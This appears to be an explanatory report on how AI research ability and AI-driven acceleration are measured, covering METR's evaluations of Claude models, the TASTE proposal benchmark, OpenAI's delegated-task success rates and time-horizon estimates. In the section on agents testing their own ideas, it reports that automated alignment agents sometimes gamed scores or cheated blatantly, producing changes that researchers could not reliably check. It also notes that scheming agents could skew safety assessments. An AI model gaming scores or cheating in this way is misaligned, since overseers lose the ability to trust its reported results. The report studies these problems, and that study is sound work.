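A score of 1 means the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the experts', and 0 means no linear relationship. The practical maximum is below 1 because the experts' own ratings are inconsistent. The dataset has 2,140 expert ratings for 1,461 arguments, so at least 782 arguments have just one rating. If 60% of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences in quality and the rest were random, a perfect judge would be expected to score about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. A fair comparison with people would measure how well one expert's ratings predict another's on the same arguments.

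### METR's tests of Claude models

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it showed poor judgment on a separate, more open-ended research task, where it chose bad measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

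METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with LMCA, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and Sunlight, an open-ended research task in which the agent also writes a report. The speedrun is a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so its results are easy to check. These tests only supplemented METR's main evidence, much of which came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.

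The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including the speedrun and LMCA. METR wanted to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Five tasks can't answer either question, because both depend on how a whole company works.

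Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the model's research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, but says it "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and the company describes the external test results as consistent with this. METR worked unpaid and drafted its own summary, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. The same model reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, so on Anthropic's account a model can earn that rating and still be far from replacing research staff.

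In November, METR (2026) published its view, as of 23 September, of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of the model's speedrun result and information from Anthropic. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but was uncertain. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

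### Choosing between research proposals

Deciding which of two proposals to pursue is a small enough piece of research judgment to test separately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how often models pick the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only labels in which the researchers reported "strong" confidence. Even so, they estimate that people agree with the labels only 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time.

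Fable 5 was right on about 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60%. Accounting for sampling error alone, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. The evidence that Fable 5 did worse than people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did better than guessing.

The labels themselves are also noisy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher independently spots it with probability *a*. Two researchers then agree with probability

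$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If *A* is 0.77, *a* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match one researcher's labels 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. This correction is rough, because labels revised after discussion are probably better than one person's first impression. It also assumes that researchers make independent mistakes. If they share a preference for fashionable topics, they will agree with each other more often than they are right, and a model without that preference will score lower because of it.

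A commenter on *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to show their ability. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used very few tokens and had no web search. More effort would not necessarily help Fable 5, since GPT-6 Astra's predictions of laboratory results did not improve when it worked almost five times as long.

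### When agents can test their ideas

Agents did much better in an August study that let them test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten alignment failures to fix. An alignment failure is a way a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). The agents proposed training methods and data, used them to train small open models, checked the models' scores on several safety benchmarks and tried again. They also had to preserve most of the models' general ability.

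The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. One measure of a method's success, calculated like the normalized gain in CL-Bench, is the share of the gap it closes between a model's original score and a perfect score. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

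The best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the agents, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates hostile conversations. These checks are good evidence that the agents had not merely gamed the scores. The study is weaker evidence that agents have better research judgment than people, because the agents reached their best methods through repeated testing, while the researchers contributed ideas.

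A simple calculation shows how much testing can make up for poor judgment. Suppose that a researcher's ideas work 20% of the time and an agent's only 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* ideas works is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

where *q* is the success rate of a single idea. An agent that can test 200 ideas has a 98% chance of finding one that works, far better than the researcher's 20% chance with a single idea. But if each test takes three months and they run one at a time, both get four tries a year. The researcher then has a 59% chance of success within the year and the agent has 8%.

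This is probably the main reason the two results can both be true. Models choosing between proposals in TASTE had to judge them without running anything, while the agents fixing alignment failures could try fixes and see what worked. Chen and colleagues also picked failures that public benchmarks already measured, so the agents didn't have to decide what to measure or how. In METR's evaluation-design task, the model has to make those decisions itself.

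Agents can go wrong when their score is a poor measure of what researchers want to know. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact in which agents often raised a score in ways that missed the spirit of the task. They also sometimes cheated blatantly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of dense jargon, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. Automating experiments can thus leave people with a lot of work they can't reliably check.

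### A lasting gap or a lag

On an optimistic reading, judgment is improving steadily but the improvement is hard to see. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that if people only ask whether an idea is good enough to use, several generations of models can get closer to that standard without seeming to improve.

Suppose that the quality of one model's designs follows a bell curve, and that each new generation raises the average by one standard deviation:

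| Average quality compared with the bar | Share of designs above the bar | Expected number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 2 below | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| 1 below | 16% | 3 |
| At the bar | 50% | 10 |
| 1 above | 84% | 17 |

If design quality improved by the same amount with each generation, the number of usable designs would probably be zero for the first two generations and then rise rapidly. METR's change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year fits this account, and a lack of usable designs doesn't rule it out. But two verbal ratings are weak evidence of a trend, and nobody knows how far above METR's bar a design must be before METR would use it.

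The gap may last because more computing power doesn't solve the training problem by itself. Developers can make a harder coding problem and check a million more answers, but they can't get the results of a three-month project in an afternoon. TASTE, with 92 pairs, is too small to detect a modest improvement from one model to the next, so it can't test whether the gap will last.

Some questions may have no adequate check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers projects that would use agents to do alignment research and combine the findings into an overall safety assessment of the next generation of agents, expressed as a probability. It argues that this assessment could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent were scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers could then believe that a badly misaligned system was safe and might discover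 the mistake only after releasing it, too late for the feedback to be useful.

So the gap may close for some kinds of judgment and persist for others. Models seem likely to get better soon at choosing which training method to try next, because agents can run many small experiments and developers can train on the outcomes. If improvement depends on direct feedback, models will get better more slowly at choosing a research program for the next two years, unless skill at the short-term choices carries over. The evaluation-design ratings are some reason to expect that it will, since models got better at designing evaluations even though that work has no quick automatic check.

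Noisy graders make it hard to confirm whether the gap in judgment will last or can close. A model that judged proposals as well as the researchers would match TASTE's labels about 77% of the time. If its judgment improved further, errors in the labels would soon make its scores level off, which could look like a lasting limit on its ability. If developers trained a model to please similar graders, its scores could rise without any improvement in judgment, making the gap seem to have closed.

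More data would reduce the random errors, but collecting enough would take a lot of work. Reliably telling a model that matches 60% of labels from one that matches 65% would take about 1,500 pairs if each model judged a separate set, 16 times as many as TASTE has. At ten minutes per proposal, one reader would need about 500 hours to read 1,500 pairs, and a discussion stage requires several readers. METR's Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal, called tasks of this kind "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

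Evaluators could carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results instead of relying on graders. This would show whose judgment was better when a model and the researchers disagreed. But it would take far more work than collecting opinions, and for ambitious proposals the results might arrive several model generations too late.

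## Comparing test scores with real work inside AI companies

AI companies run a rough version of that experiment every day, because their researchers give agents real work and see whether the results are usable. In 2026, OpenAI and Google began publishing their success rates, which are far lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons. Yet METR estimates that AI has already helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before.

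### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that people in its research organization gave to coding agents. OpenAI used another AI agent to classify the outcomes, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, since they tend to do best on work with a clear outcome.

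Success rates rose between January and July, but over the preceding six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI published a second post in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any human intervention:

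| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates at least doubled in seven months, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated. This could have lowered the later rates if researchers came to trust agents with harder work, or raised them if researchers learned what agents do badly and stopped delegating it.

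Agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If a company delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, its overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to four-fifths of the total, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. A shift like this may have happened at OpenAI, where monitoring was one of the categories of agent use that grew most between January and August, measured in tokens.

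### Naam's comparison

Google published similar data in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

The projections start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index is useful because few models have taken all the same tests. It assumes that a model's score *s* on a benchmark depends on the model's ability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

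$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model that scores 90% on an easy benchmark can have the same ECI score as one that scores 30% on a hard benchmark. The ECI scale has no natural unit, so a score can't be read directly as a task length. Forecasters instead fit the relation between ECI scores and METR horizons for models that have both, then use it to estimate horizons for other models. Epoch AI found that progress on both measures had sped up since 2023, which gives the conversion some support. But the estimates carry over any error in METR's horizons, and the conversion adds its own.

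Naam also projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. If the 33-fold comparison uses the same 12 minutes, the projected horizon in that comparison is about 6.6 hours.

Twelve minutes sounds absurdly short for agents that complete 46% of tasks of two to four hours. It follows from how slowly success falls with length. METR's logistic curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups:

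| Horizon from the fitted curve | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

This is a crude fit with two points per curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to the 12 that Naam's ratios imply, and it supports Naam's complaint that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts. The 50% horizon grew faster, doubling about every five months, though that is slower than METR's 3.6 months. It outpaced the 80% horizon because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve.

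### How much of the gap is real

The ratio depends heavily on which projection is used. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which would put Astra's 80% horizon at roughly 7 to 10 hours. That is close to the 6.6-hour projection behind the 33-fold ratio and far below the other projection of 26.7 hours. The 33-fold ratio is therefore the fairer one to debate, though METR's 80% horizons are disputed.

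One objection that Naam answers in an addendum is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in someone else's hardware, or for a speedup that doesn't exist. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a share *c* of delegated tasks can't be done by anyone, and an agent completes a share *p* of the rest, its measured success rate is

$$s = (1-c)\,p$$

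If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 80%, so any ordinary agent's 80% horizon would be close to zero. Suppose a quarter of the tasks in each of OpenAI's two October groups were impossible. Agents would then have succeeded on 61% and 47% of the possible tasks, and the fitted 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to nearly an hour. That would cut the 33-fold gap to about ninefold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share, and a quarter is probably too high.

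The human times may matter even more. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its own repository they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a 12-minute task there could take one of METR's contractors between one and three and a half hours. That alone would shrink the gap to between twofold and sevenfold, and also correcting for the impossible tasks could close it entirely. But the sizes of both corrections are guesses, and OpenAI's estimates, which nobody has checked against measured times, could also be wrong in the other direction.

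These replies explain the gap, but it still matters to employers. An employer who wants to know which of a team's tasks an agent can take over should consider how long those tasks take the team. The impossible tasks count too, since somebody has to discover that they are impossible. METR calls its own tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has no scoring program. Even in its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks.

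METR's November suite gives some direct support to Naam's view. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do worse on costlier tasks, and that the agents' results on those tasks are closer to OpenAI's. At least part of the gap therefore seems to come from which tasks are included in tests.

Naam's figures also omit Anthropic, which may be far ahead of OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October. These results can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's tasks were chosen for difficulty and have no human completion times. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's, and until it does, outsiders can't determine whether it is far ahead.

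### From finished tasks to faster research

A company's agents could fail most long tasks and still make its research much faster. Agents are cheap to run in parallel, they do many short jobs, and a failed attempt sometimes takes up only a few minutes of a researcher's time. A company could also gain little from agents that write nearly all its code, if its projects mostly wait for computing power or decisions.

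By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In October, the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and use at the 90th percentile came to $23,000. These figures measure how much agents run, and OpenAI notes that switching to a more expensive model would also raise spending. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

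Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Agents tend to write a lot of code, some of it for work that nobody would have bothered with before.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, a question that gets closer to the agents' value. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, or 1.67 times as much per person. However, the question was hypothetical, and no one had to make the trade.

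Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines "serial labor acceleration" to make claims about AI and productivity easier to test. The acceleration is fourfold if AI is as useful to a company as having staff who work, think and hold meetings four times as fast without AI. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

Even a real fourfold gain in labor wouldn't make models improve four times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In a simple model, if labor gets faster by a factor *L* while computing power stays the same, the pace of research rises by

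$$A = L^{\alpha}$$

where *α* measures how much progress depends on labor. If labor and computing power matter equally, *α* is 0.5, and fourfold labor doubles the pace. By the same formula, a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI would need labor to be 2.9 times as fast. The true value of *α* is unknown, and it could change as agents find ways to get more from each experiment. OpenAI makes a similar point without the formula: as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

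### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure a speedup from AI is to randomize whether people use it. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models had time horizons of about an hour or less and the people using them had little to gain from an assistant unfamiliar with their work. But it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how fast they work.

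A follow-up study had problems with recruitment and time measurement. In its February update, METR (2026) says it cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Its time records were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. If a developer spends an hour moving between three agents working on three tasks, there is no obvious way to say how long each task took. The raw results showed some evidence of a speedup, and METR thought it likely that developers gained more from AI than a year earlier, but it considered the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

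Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how badly people calibrate such answers. METR (2026) also ran its own survey that month, which asked about speed and value separately because the two can differ. A researcher who uses an agent to make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but the gain in value is much smaller if only one chart was worth making.

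METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids several of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

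This pilot compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how either compares with working without AI. The task also suits agents unusually well, because a program can measure the running time after every change. But the design could be repeated with each new model, and it includes the time people spend directing the model and checking its work, which a benchmark horizon leaves out.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

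In its November report, METR tried to measure how much a whole company had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

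The resulting estimate of about twice the earlier pace compares the recent improvement in Anthropic's models with their improvement from March 2024 to October 2025, and only on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described it more loosely, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The models' judgment could be improving much more slowly than their performance on well-specified tasks.

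The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low.

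Unreleased models also account for some of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

None of this shows that AI caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. A company that buys more computing power or hires more people would also expect its models to improve faster.

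The case for a larger role for AI rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but that its analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. Without that analysis, it is much harder to forecast progress in 2027.

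Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

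OpenAI has published a different sign of acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured their log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't seen. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. This makes it less likely that the acceleration is limited to Anthropic or to benchmarks that developers train for. But larger training runs also lower log-perplexity, so we can't tell from this measure how much of the change is due to AI's contribution and how much to more computing power.

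### One model by three measures

GPT-6 Astra has a measured horizon, and by October OpenAI's researchers could use it in their own work. The following comparison treats OpenAI's success rates and METR's estimate of acceleration as if they described Astra, although the success rates also cover other models and METR's estimate comes from Anthropic.

| Measure | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
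| Benchmark horizon | about 40 hours at 50% success | Clearly specified tasks, with human time mostly estimated for newcomers |
| Delegated-task success rate | 35% of 4-to-8-hour tasks, without help | Tasks that researchers chose to give to agents |
| Acceleration estimate | about 1.7 times due to AI | How much faster models improve because of AI, including its effects on work nobody delegated |

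The benchmark curve predicts that Astra would complete about 84 of 100 delegated tasks that would each take a researcher six hours, assuming a 40-hour horizon and the slope used in earlier examples. At the rate OpenAI measured, it would complete 35 without help.

Suppose a researcher needs half an hour to check each result and then does all the failed tasks personally. Checking takes 50 hours and the 65 failed tasks take 390, so the researcher spends 440 hours instead of 600, a speedup of 1.4 times. If these tasks make up 60% of the researcher's work and nothing else changes, the speedup on the whole job is only 1.2 times.

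The gain is much larger when agents get help. OpenAI's September data suggest that for every long task agents finish alone, they finish at least one more with help. Suppose another 35 tasks succeed after an hour of help each. The researcher would spend 265 hours on the 100 tasks, and the job would go 1.5 times as fast. A team that counted only unaided successes would miss more than half of that gain.

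But the 1.5-times gain is in labor. If computing power matters equally, that gain speeds up research by only 1.2 times, well short of 1.7. Researchers might make up the difference by having agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or by delegating far more than 60% of their work. Anthropic's agents may also be better than these borrowed numbers assume, or METR's estimate of AI's contribution may be too high. The companies hold most of the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations.
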